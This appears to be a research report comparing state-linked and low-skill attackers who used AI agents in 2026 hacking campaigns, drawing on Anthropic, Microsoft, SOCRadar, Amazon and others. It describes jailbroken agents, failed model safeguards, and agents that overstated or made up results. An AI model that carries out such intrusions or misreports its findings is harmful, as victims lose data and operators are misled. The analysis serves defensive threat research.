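American records contain some information about other states, but from a rival's point of view. Cyber Command justified its AI request partly by saying that China was investing heavily in AI to gain an advantage. Rudd told the Senate that China had built a substantial cyber force with support from its defence, security and technology companies. On AI, he said only that America's adversaries used it "for similar purposes as we do". He described Iran and North Korea as sponsors of increasingly capable hackers, and Russia as a state that encourages or at least tolerates criminal ones. These statements are evidence of organisation and intent, but they don't show whether any of the four states has built its own hacking agents.

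Booz Allen says that suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. If that is right, it shows more than a budget could, because somebody has used the tools on real targets. But Booz Allen's wording leaves both the hackers' identity and their use of autonomous tools uncertain, and the company wants the United States to spend more on such tools.

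Cyber Command has even less reason to publicise what allies such as Britain and Israel are building. Any of these governments could have a large programme without a public budget line, or hide one inside a general intelligence budget. The lack of a public document is therefore very weak evidence that a government has no programme. The detail available about the United States doesn't show that it is ahead either, since some of that detail exists only because Congress has to approve the spending.

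### The same models at both ends

American military hackers and novices increasingly start from the same commercial models or closely related ones. Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer until September 2026, said in April that the command was building systems that let operators switch between models from any company or country. Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*, quotes him allowing for operators who want an "open-source made-in-China model", which a novice can also download.

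Some government users get a model later than the public does. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly in July, but Defense One reported it reached federal customers in August, through a service with the necessary security approval.

If a government team and a novice use the same model, improvements to it help both, so the gap between them depends on what the government can add. A good scaffold adds little on short tasks, but secret information may add much more. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that a task force from the NSA and Cyber Command is working out how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks. An AI agent on such a network could in principle use intercepted messages, maps of a target's systems and security flaws that the NSA has kept secret. A novice with the same model would have to start with what is visible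 from the internet.

Military hackers can also spend months inside a foreign network without fear of arrest at home, and Rudd told the Senate that a new national cyber strategy gave them more room to act. But their legal authority comes with checks that criminals can ignore. Kosiba said that NSA staff would always have to "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. Novotny ruled out releasing a tool with no human in the loop, and said that Cyber Command would have to prove that a model avoided places like hospitals and schools. These checks probably make the government slower to use a new model than an amateur who doesn't care what else the agent hits.

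## Case reports: state-linked and organised teams

Companies that sell access to AI models can see some of what hackers do with them, because the work passes through the companies' servers. Anthropic publishes reports on groups it has caught and gives each group a "GTG" number. Four of the reported cases involve a state, a trained team or an established criminal network.

The four cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and it says the cases it published in 2026 were the most notable and novel, not typical ones. A government that builds its agents in-house, or runs an open-weight model on its own machines, won't appear. None of the 2026 hacking cases involved a Mythos-class model. The cases therefore probably understate what the best-equipped states can do, and they can't show how often AI-assisted attacks succeed.

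| Operation | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Targets | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | A Chinese state-sponsored group ("high confidence") | About 30 organisations | "A handful" |
| GTG-20006 | Hackers whose methods and targets are "consistent with" Russian state espionage (no confidence level) | More than 20 organisations | Email from at least eight organisations, plus several other thefts |
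| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, probably in the city of Changsha (no confidence level) | About 50 organisations | An education company, a retailer and a government agency |
| GTG-50014 | "Suspected" affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | No total given | Several companies, and through them the data of hundreds to thousands of their customers |

### GTG-1002

Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group was using Claude Code against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned the accounts as it found them.

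The hackers had built a scaffold that ran many copies of Claude at once and kept track of each attack. The result was a purpose-built agent, though the model was on public sale and most of the hacking tools were free programs that security testers use. An operator entered a target, and the agent studied it, looked for weaknesses and reported back. People then decided whether to break in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic estimates that each attack needed perhaps four to six such decisions. The agent did most of the rest, including sorting the stolen data by its value as intelligence.

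Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. If people did only the remaining 10 to 20%, one person could cover work that used to take five to ten people. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's research on dangerous capabilities, gave Congress a figure at the top of that range in December 2025, when he testified that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

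Two examples in Anthropic's report suggest an even smaller human share. The AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. Getting data out of a database took the AI two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Across both tasks, the operator spent about one minute for every 20 to 26 minutes the AI worked. But an agent may do much more or less in a minute than a person, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the 80 to 90%.

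The estimate also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the scaffold was the hardest part and took a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Building one therefore saves time only for someone with many targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that the scaffold takes 1,000 hours to build, and that attacking one organisation takes 100 hours of human work without it and 15 hours with it. At 85 hours saved per target, a group would come out ahead from the twelfth target and would save 1,550 hours overall with 30 targets. Someone who wanted to break into a single company would need 1,015 hours instead of 100.

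Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anyone can test a password by trying it, but recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public takes some knowledge of the target, and a novice would be more likely to miss it.

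Most of the attacks failed. If "a handful" means about five, the group broke into one target in six. Anthropic doesn't explain the failures, so they could have come from good defences, the model's mistakes or the bans.

### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers criticised the November 2025 report heavily, mostly because outsiders could check so little of it. It named no victims and didn't explain how Anthropic had connected the attackers to China. It also left out "indicators of compromise", the technical traces, such as network addresses, that help other defenders look for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defence agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks. But she wrote on LinkedIn that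 outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had to step in.

The Stack reported harsher reactions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta had released open models, so both companies had an interest in the argument. A security specialist known as djnn said the paper "smells like bullshit" because it lacked verifiable detail.

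Anthropic's announcement originally said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". The first version had exaggerated the speed by a factor of hundreds, which didn't help Anthropic's case, because the report's main claim was about how much the AI did by itself.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He also told CyberScoop that Anthropic blamed China partly because the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein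 said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose. The working hours are weak evidence by themselves, since an ordinary private company in the same time zone would keep them too.

A month later, Graham repeated the main claims to Congress under oath, including that Anthropic had high confidence in the attribution and that most of the attacks failed. His testimony makes it less likely that Anthropic invented or knowingly exaggerated the case, but it isn't independent confirmation. The letter that US senators Hassan and Ernst sent to the national cyber director isn't either, because it relies on Anthropic's account.

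Beaumont's objection doesn't really contradict Anthropic, which had reported that the group used mostly standard tools. Anthropic claimed that an AI, rather than a team of people, had operated them. Easterly's questions are harder to answer because they concern that claim. Without the logs, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the AI did 85% of the work or 50%.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model, whose developer was likely to notice them, when they could build something in-house. She suspected that they wanted publicity, perhaps as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better than the open-weight models they could run privately, and that they hoped to finish before anyone noticed.

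Other evidence makes the general pattern more believable. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity published a report, with indicators, on a suspected Chinese group. Volexity concluded with "a high degree of confidence" that the group was using language models, partly because some of the group's decisions made no sense. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong holding stolen code and operators' logs. Chinese operators had used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model against governments and financial companies, and had broken into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan.

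In these cases, outside investigators found Chinese operators using commercial AI in real attacks, though their findings don't confirm GTG-1002 itself. The Council on Foreign Relations called the 2025 operation "the dawn of a new era for AI agents in cyberattacks", but noted that people had monitored the agents' work. The operation probably took place much as Anthropic describes, and the attribution to China is plausible. The 80 to 90% figure is best treated as a rough estimate from Anthropic, the only party that could see the logs.

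### GTG-20006

The evidence for the Russian case is better because a second company saw the attacks from the victims' side. On 31 July 2026, six weeks before Anthropic's account, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign against hotel Wi-Fi users, which it attributed to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard, a team that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft dated the sub-group's AI-assisted operations to February and said that AI supported "a significant portion" of the campaign. The security company ReliaQuest had reported part of this activity a week before Microsoft did.

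Microsoft and Anthropic didn't work entirely independently. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, and Anthropic described its attribution as consistent with public reporting. But they had different kinds of evidence, because Microsoft could observe attacks on its customers and Anthropic could see what the hackers asked the AI to do.

Anthropic also published indicators this time. Martin (2026) writes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts largely applauded the new report, although it still gave no overall figures for misuse.

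The hackers' targets included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and drone companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic counts more than 20 targeted organisations. It also says the group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, so the number of targets depends on whether scanned organisations are included.

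The group used AI at every stage. AI helped build target lists, run the phishing operation, carry out parts of the intrusions, keep access to stolen accounts and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People made each targeting decision and refined the automated workflows when needed. Some routine jobs, such as collecting new data from accounts the group already controlled, ran on a schedule with no one involved.

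The group's confirmed thefts included email from at least eight organisations, among them a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute, and copies of mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. They also included more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on more than half a million companies, from a North African government technology authority. The group also broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels, which gave it a way to reach Ukrainian officials and drone makers while they were travelling.

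Midnight Blizzard was stealing government email long before it had these agents. Microsoft found that one of the campaign's main ways of taking over accounts wasn't fundamentally new, and that the group had used it since August 2024. Much of the uplift was therefore probably in throughput rather than new abilities.

The most important exception may be avoiding detection. AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malicious programs, and altered any that were recognised until they no longer were. Defenders used to make work for attackers each time they learned to recognise a tool, because somebody had to rebuild it. Anthropic argues that AI has reversed this, "at least in theory". But an altered program can still behave suspiciously once it is running, and three companies reported on the group within about seven months of the first AI-assisted operations that Microsoft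 describes.

### GTG-10007

Anthropic calls GTG-10007 an espionage operation, but the members it describes don't sound like intelligence officers. Two were undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan province. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at QiAnXin, another security company.

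The group broke into organisations, studied foreign government networks, searched security products for flaws, wrote malware and collected intelligence in parallel. Thirteen AI agents gathered material, including public US military documents, from websites on a schedule, and a connected system summarised it in the style of intelligence reports. The group's members mostly built these systems and read the results. They became more directly involved when an intrusion gave them access to a network, and some of the research continued while they were away.

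Anthropic confirms three thefts or break-ins. The group copied hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems and showed it could alter them, and took citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic also says the group limited its hands-on intrusions to victims inside China. These statements are consistent only if an automated system took the agency's records without a person directing the intrusion, and Anthropic doesn't explain this.

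The most impressive part of the case is the search for zero-days, in which one automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a single month. That number isn't directly comparable to Google's worldwide count of 90 for all of 2025, because Google counted only flaws that attackers had successfully used. If the false-alarm rate were the same as Mythos Preview's on curl, a dozen candidates would include two or three real flaws, though the rate for network equipment may well be lower.

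The group's other discoveries included several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which it verified in its own lab. It also built working exploits for several families of network and security devices, then tried to break into devices of the same kinds belonging to governments around the world. Anthropic doesn't report that any of those attempts succeeded.

Whether this group counts as an elite team depends on the measure. On RAND's scale, it seems to fall between one broadly capable person and ten experienced professionals, although Anthropic doesn't give the group's budget or full size. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the group had the kind of state help that the higher levels involve. It was closer to the top in finding zero-days, but its confirmed break-ins were mostly at ordinary organisations.

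The students are probably best described as a skilled group that AI helped to do one kind of elite work. They knew enough to set up a research process, give it a lab and check the results, all of which a novice with the same subscription would have had trouble doing. This counts against the expectation that AI will mainly help the least skilled.

It is also unclear who the work was for. The intelligence collected matched the interests of the Chinese state, which may have asked for it, but the operators may equally have hoped to sell it or impress an employer. One of the students was trying to join a Chinese security company. General Rudd claims that China's cyber force draws on such companies, which would make the distinction between state and private work less sharp.

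### The ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal group known for stealing data from large organisations and threatening to publish it. Anthropic disrupted several groups of hackers that it suspects are affiliates, each with its own tools. Many of their attacks began with stolen passwords or access keys. One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for keys that developers had accidentally left inside.

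Once inside a network, the operators often gave the AI a general goal and let it work out the details. Anthropic thinks they often didn't understand the networks they were in. This is the closest any of the four cases comes to how a novice works, and it supports the idea that an attacker no longer needs to learn every victim's systems. But the operators already had a supply of stolen keys and knew which data a company would pay to keep private.

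These attacks were very fast. In one case, an affiliate went from one stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, the attackers were stealing data in bulk within hours of first getting access. Intruders often go unnoticed for days, so many companies would discover a theft like this only after it was over.

Attacks on suppliers had the most victims. An affiliate broke into one software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, the digital passes that keep users logged in, from over 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours, or roughly one set a minute. AI agents did nearly all the work. A separate attack on another provider exposed data from thousands of customer organisations.

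Some of this speed and scale did not come from AI. A supplier that holds 200 customers' data is a good target with or without AI, and ShinyHunters carried out large thefts before these cases. AI seems to have helped by analysing how each provider's systems worked and building tools to copy data from many customers at once. Anthropic's report doesn't compare these attacks with the affiliates' earlier ones, so it can't show how many more victims they reached because of AI.

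The affiliates also stole victims' keys to AI services and used them to run their own attacks, so the victims paid for the computing and the activity appeared under the victims' names. The affiliates used one key for about three weeks. The French-speaking operator left his own server address and several of his passwords exposed.

### The cases on the six measures

The cases provide little evidence about hardened targets. GTG-1002 broke into major technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic calls these targets high-value, but that doesn't mean they were well defended. The Russian hackers and the ShinyHunters affiliates often avoided strong defences by going through a supplier or a traveller, or by using a stolen password. These methods can work against a well-defended organisation, but they don't show that an AI agent could have got through the defences directly.

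Zero-days mattered much less than GTG-10007's results might suggest. Anthropic says none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, and GTG-1002 broke into its targets using mostly standard tools.

The ShinyHunters affiliates reached the most victims. Even their smaller supplier attack affected about 200 organisations, while GTG-1002 succeeded against only a handful. This doesn't make the criminals better hackers, because a spy agency may want one particular ministry and have little use for data from 200 random companies.

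Anthropic reports almost nothing about cost. The estimate that one operator did the work of ten suggests a large saving on labour, but it leaves out the cost of the scaffold, the group's network infrastructure and the failed attacks. The affiliates with stolen AI keys avoided paying for some of their computing, and stolen keys would help an amateur just as much.

All four groups were caught, which is why there are reports about them. Graham testified that Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks of its first confirmed attacks. That is much sooner than Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage, but Anthropic was monitoring the attackers' use of its model, not the victims' networks. A team that rents access to a model is also monitored by the company that provides it.

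The Russian hackers show most clearly what a capable team can do with stolen material. They took the complete development software for a drone's vision system, spent several days analysing it with AI, and recovered the product's design, parts list and suppliers, along with details of an unannounced product. The AI did much of the analysis, but a person had already chosen drone technology as the target.

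### What a novice would have lacked

Anthropic argues that criminals and states now have the same advanced capabilities, and that intent distinguishes them more than sophistication does. The cases support this as far as labour is concerned, because small groups did research, programming and data processing that used to take many people. But Anthropic also found that people kept control of choosing targets, making money and reviewing results. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step of the operation.

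Choosing targets takes more than a list of vulnerable companies. The Russian group understood that hotel Wi-Fi could give it access to Ukrainian officials, and the ShinyHunters affiliates understood that one software provider could give them access to 200 other companies. A novice could get either idea from a general model, but couldn't use it to find out what a government wants to know this month, which a state team learns from the people it works for.

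The teams could also keep an operation going longer than a novice is likely to. GTG-1002's agent kept detailed records, so a different operator could take over an attack or resume it after an interruption. The group also appears to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. GTG-10007 saved its target lists, passwords and instructions between sessions. A novice's agent can save files too, but a novice has no colleagues to continue the work if he gives up or loses his account.

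The attackers in all four cases used tools they had built or adapted themselves. Of the expert teams' advantages, this one is probably shrinking fastest. Anthropic says that free agent frameworks now reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had to build, and that several of the groups it caught used them. A novice who downloads such a framework avoids the 1,000 hours in the invented example above, but still has to check that the agent's reports are accurate.

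State-linked and organised teams have ways to use what they steal, which are harder for a novice to get than software. The Russian hackers served a state that wanted drone technology, and GTG-1002 had other teams waiting to use its access. The ShinyHunters affiliates had extortion sites, buyers and, in one case, an online shop for stolen payment cards. One affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he was also extorting. A novice with the same terabyte of stolen data would still have to find someone willing to pay for it.

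## Case reports: people with little skill and general models

Some lone attackers in the public record, none backed by a government, have broken into hundreds of systems. In an early case, Anthropic reported in 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code in a data extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking man who in September 2025 added AI to a deception he had been running on Telegram for years, though his work was more fraud than hacking.

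The 2026 cases are better documented because investigators recovered the attackers' logs, notes or instructions to their AI agents. In some of these cases, the models' safeguards failed.

### How little the attackers knew

A mistake that an expert wouldn't make, or a problem that the attacker tried and failed to solve, is better evidence of low skill than short instructions to an AI agent. An expert who trusts the agent may also give short instructions, having no reason to spell out every step.

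In June 2026 the research group OALABS described more than 1,000 recovered sessions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Help Net Security reports that the man who ran them broke into at least 14 companies, mostly by giving Claude vague instructions. Claude found each target's exposed services, looked for weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them and collected the data. OALABS thinks Claude supplied much of the structure and technical skill that he seemed to lack.

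He also made mistakes that exposed his work and identity. He ran the agents on someone else's server, and the owner noticed and copied his whole working folder, including the logs. He asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name and education. Later, while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address. OALABS believes he is a young man in Ethiopia.

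These mistakes suggest carelessness more than poor hacking skills. He had managed to get onto that server, and his folder contained several copies of Claude Code stolen from other people, so this was probably not his first break-in. There is fairly good evidence that he had little skill, but only weak evidence that he was a complete novice.

The security company SOCRadar found clearer signs of inexperience in a French-speaking operator it calls BabidiGhost. Over nine days in November 2026, he typed 1,801 plain-language orders to an AI agent, which attacked more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. According to ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026), he couldn't find his own output files, a problem an experienced hacker would be unlikely to have.

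He also gave about 200 orders a day, and the agent sent only 5,779 requests to its model in total, or about three per order. If each request was one step of the agent's work, the agent averaged about three steps between orders. It did the technical work, but he directed it much more often than the phrase "autonomous hacking" suggests.

A week after its first analysis, SOCRadar published another, based on the server where the agent had run. It covered nearly six weeks instead of nine days, and SOCRadar now rated the attacker's skill as low to moderate, according to ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026). Investigators' estimate of a person's skill can therefore change within a week, even when they have thousands of his own words.

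BabidiGhost didn't use a general model as it comes, either. His agent was built on the tools of a more skilled crew, BlackHatSect0r (Faisal, 2026, *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*). So some of the skill in his attacks was theirs.

The best evidence of low skill comes from Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). It describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. A firewall controls what traffic can enter a network. The owners had left the firewalls' login pages open to the internet and protected them only with weak passwords, so the attacker didn't need a software flaw to get in.

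Amazon's analysts could read the attacker's code and working notes. The code worked but broke in unusual situations. The notes recorded repeated failures, and the attacker couldn't fix a broken attack program or think of another approach when the AI's plan didn't fit the network. Amazon graded the attacker's skill as low to medium. These failures differ from vague orders because they happened on tasks the attacker wanted to complete.

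The evidence of low skill is weakest for the hacker who got the most attention. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, reports that in October 2026 Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents break into the websites of more than 100 companies. The hacker's instructions came to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, but they outlined preferred tactics, so the hacker probably knew something about hacking. The hacker was also running Cairn, an open-source platform for AI agents, apparently with two different models. Fagerland's main claim, that the agents could complete an intrusion without human help, could be true whatever the hacker's level of skill.

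RAND tested the participants in its trial beforehand, but nobody tested the people in these cases, so none of the cases shows what a true novice can do.

Attackers can also be skilled in one area and not in another, so a single skill rating is misleading. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of logs that several attackers left behind, describes a man who knew the bulk email business well but could barely program. He had AI build and run his whole mailing system. The system never authenticated its messages properly, and the AI spent much of its time fixing problems caused by its own earlier changes. Another attacker, who understood little about programming, had AI write software for flooding websites with traffic. He already seemed to control almost 2,000 hijacked televisions, so he either had some other skill or got access to them from someone else.

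Talos concludes that attackers' existing skill largely determines what they get out of AI. Unskilled people ended up with working programs they couldn't improve, while advanced attackers built pipelines for finding zero-days. Talos bases this conclusion on a handful of examples, and most of the unskilled people it describes were using AI to write software. The conclusion may apply less to someone who also lets an agent carry out the attack.

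### A hacktivist who built his own tools

In spring 2026 a lone French speaker used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic calls him GTG-50029 and presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level activists into advanced attackers.

The details suggest that he had some skill to begin with. He built his own software to find access keys for AI services that other people had accidentally published, and ran the campaign on those keys for a month. He also exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software, in effect a zero-day, after testing the attack on a practice copy he had built. The attack worked against at least four victims. At one organisation, he tampered with the backups so that restoring them would let him back in.

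Claude helped to write and debug his tools, so their quality doesn't prove that he could have made them alone. But his methods also required knowing that a practice copy was worth building and that the victim would turn to its backups. An agent might have suggested either idea, and it isn't clear from Anthropic's account who had them. Still, his methods look more like those of the students in Changsha than those of a man who couldn't find his own files.

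He broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations he was tracking. Anthropic estimates that he took 12 to 26 gigabytes of database copies, including details of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and students' application records. From another system he took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. He combined this data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks to build a search engine where visitors could search by name for people connected with the political movement.

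### What a break-in cost

Fagerland's case gives the best public figures for the economics of this kind of attack. The Chinese-speaking hacker started on 25 September, with online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan as the targets. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into more than 100, and Fagerland estimated that they had used about $5,000 worth of model time. In round numbers:

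success rate = 100 / 1,200 ≈ 8.3%

cost per attempt = $5,000 / 1,200 ≈ $4.17

cost per break-in = $5,000 / 100 = $50

On these figures, an attempt was worth making if

0.083 × payoff > $4.17,

so the hacker would cover the model costs by making an average of just $50 from each successful break-in. That leaves out the hacker's own time and any rented computers. Writing 100 characters takes no time at all, but going through the results of 100 break-ins and finding a use for them could take weeks.

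A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours, so 100 break-ins would take about 2,300 hours. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to work that long, although an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's. The campaign had lasted about three weeks, or 504 hours, so on average at least four or five agents must have been working at once, and many more counting failed attempts.

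The 8% may be too low, because agents could still have been working on some of the 1,200 sites and would have broken into a few more. It could also be too high, since the count relies at least partly on the agents' own records, which tend to overstate results. SOCRadar found that BabidiGhost's agent had made up results at least once, and counted only the damage it had evidence for.

The other attackers' figures are patchier.

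| Attacker | Targets tried | Broken into | Success rate | Recorded cost of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking hacker | More than 1,200 websites | More than 100 | About 8% | About $5,000 |
| BabidiGhost | 19,979 servers | 1,093 | 5.5% | About $27 |
| GTG-50029 | 42 organisations | At least 14 | At least 33% | Unknown; used stolen keys |
| Firewall attacker | Unknown | More than 600 devices | Unknown | Unknown |
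| OALABS' attacker | Unknown | At least 14 companies | Unknown | Unknown |

The targets were too different for these rates to show which attacker was more skilled. The hacktivist spent a month on a few dozen organisations he had chosen for their politics. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) counts 1,093 servers that one man's agent took over in four weeks, all running the same program, which companies use to look at their own databases. Once the agent had a way into one neglected server, it could try the same method on the next.

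The $27 works out at about two and a half cents per server, but it is the agent's recorded bill and may be incomplete. AI may also have contributed less to these takeovers than to the rest of his campaign. ThreatRoundup notes that ready-made attack programs for the flaws were already public, so a script kiddie without AI could probably have got into many of the same servers, but would have had more trouble knowing what to do once inside.

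### Where the attacks stopped

The attacker Amazon described did badly against hardened targets. The notes describe systems the owners had already patched and services the attacker couldn't reach. In one network where the attacker already had a foothold, the notes describe the most important systems as "well-protected". The attacker generally moved on to an easier target after meeting such obstacles.

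That approach still did a lot of harm. In several organisations, the attacker moved from the firewall into the internal network and stole the complete database of staff passwords. The attacker also targeted backup systems, which criminals often do before locking a company's files and demanding a ransom.

BabidiGhost had similar trouble. SOCRadar examined 14 of his targets in depth. He fully breached two, partly breached three, failed to breach four, and only scouted the other five. He thus got at least partway into five of the nine he seriously attacked, though SOCRadar doesn't seem to have picked the 14 at random. His agent found 49 bank addresses but couldn't reach any of them, because the banks accepted connections only from approved locations. Elsewhere, a second login step stopped 11 of the agent's programs, and more than 180 failed against a cryptocurrency exchange. Faisal reports that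 every successful intrusion exploited a basic flaw, such as a weak password or outdated software.

The provider revoked BabidiGhost's key to the model on 14 November, and the agent stopped responding. But he was giving orders again as late as 25 November.

Fagerland saw agents get further. In one attack, they found no weakness in a large company's public application, so they searched for the company's other systems. They found a control panel and, after hours of trial and error, reported finding a subtle flaw and using it to get in. "It's not script kiddie stuff," said Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades.

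When a plan failed, Amazon's attacker in February usually couldn't find another approach, whereas these agents found one unaided. This suggests that a person's lack of skill now limits the result less than it did at the start of the year. One example can't establish how often agents manage this, and better models may not fully explain the difference, because the two attackers used AI in different ways.

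The agents also went around the company's defences. They couldn't break into the application they tried first, but got in through the control panel, which was easier. A big company can have thousands of systems on the internet, and it may protect the important ones well but forget about others. An agent that can keep trying at $4 per attempt is well suited to finding the forgotten ones. But that is a different achievement from beating a security team that is watching, and none of these cases clearly involved such a team.

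Payment companies are probably the hardest-looking targets that agents have reached in such cases, since they have strong reasons to protect their data. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes an attacker whose agents broke into three of them and stole 737,793 cards. If the companies' defences were good, this would be a warning that cheap agents can now break into well-protected targets, but we can't judge those defences from the number of cards stolen.

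### What the victims lost

The Chinese-speaking hacker's list of victims includes large companies, but those that responded have described little damage. The farm equipment maker Deere told Reuters it had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hacker had reached a separate site that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins said it was looking into a possible attack on a website run by an outside supplier. Two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins, and the others on the list didn't reply.

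Victims have reasons to play down an attack, and Reuters couldn't determine how much data the hacker had taken. But at least two of the three well-known companies were talking about sites peripheral to their business, which fits the idea that agents find the systems a company cares least about. The evidence supports the claim that one hacker broke into a website belonging to Deere, but not the broader claim that the hacker broke into Deere.

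There is also little evidence of profit. The agent in OALABS' case wrote a report on each successful break-in, estimating the data's value in dollars, and eventually gave its user a list of ways to make money from the break-ins. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any. BabidiGhost's phishing captured at least seven payment cards, and his agent also delivered 7,647 emails demanding a fake €52 fine from people in Belgium. He may have earned more by selling data, but SOCRadar's evidence doesn't include his total earnings.

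Other people using agents have stolen more valuable data. Reuters mentions a campaign that the Israeli firm Gambit Security documented in September, in which agents helped attackers breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 card records. The account doesn't make clear how skilled the attackers were, so we can't tell from it whether selling stolen data is still a problem mainly for beginners.

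An attacker who makes no money still harms the people whose data he took. BabidiGhost stole an insurer's customer database and about 8.6 gigabytes of files from Belgian municipalities, and he was collecting bank account numbers along with names and contact details. The hacktivist didn't need a buyer, because the aim was to publish the information. AI may therefore remove more of the work for someone who wants to expose people or cause disruption than for someone who wants to be paid.

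### The attackers nobody sees

Most of these people are known because they were careless, so an attacker who locked his server would be missing from these reports. Amazon found its attacker's notes on a server that anyone could open. BabidiGhost also left his home directory open, with his orders and the stolen data in it. Fagerland discovered the Chinese-speaking hacker by searching the internet for copies of Cairn that their users had left exposed. Talos' logs came from hackers who had put them online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

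Published cases probably make attackers who use AI look less skilled than they are, because careless beginners are easier to find than careful professionals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 beginners and 100 professionals are using agents, and that researchers find 20% of the beginners but only 2% of the professionals. The public would read about 20 beginners and two professionals, so beginners would make up 91% of the known cases but only half of all cases.

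Carelessness, such as leaving a server exposed, isn't a reliable sign of low skill, though. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes exposed AI infrastructure belonging to affiliates of two organised extortion groups. *Researchers Discover Cybercrime Server Containing AI Tools, Phishing Kits and Stolen Data* (Kathir, 2026) reports that BlackHatSect0r, whose tools BabidiGhost used, also had an exposed server.

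Missing failures cause a different error. Someone who asks an agent to attack a company, gets nowhere and gives up after an evening leaves no victim and usually no report. If N people try, a share s of them succeed, and researchers find and write up a share f of the successful ones, the number of published cases is

N × s × f.

Case reports can prove that a person with little skill is able to break into many systems with AI. We can't use them to estimate how likely the next such person is to succeed, because they don't show how many people tried. If researchers find a tenth of the successes, there will be five published cases whether 100 people try and half succeed or 1,000 people try and 5% succeed.

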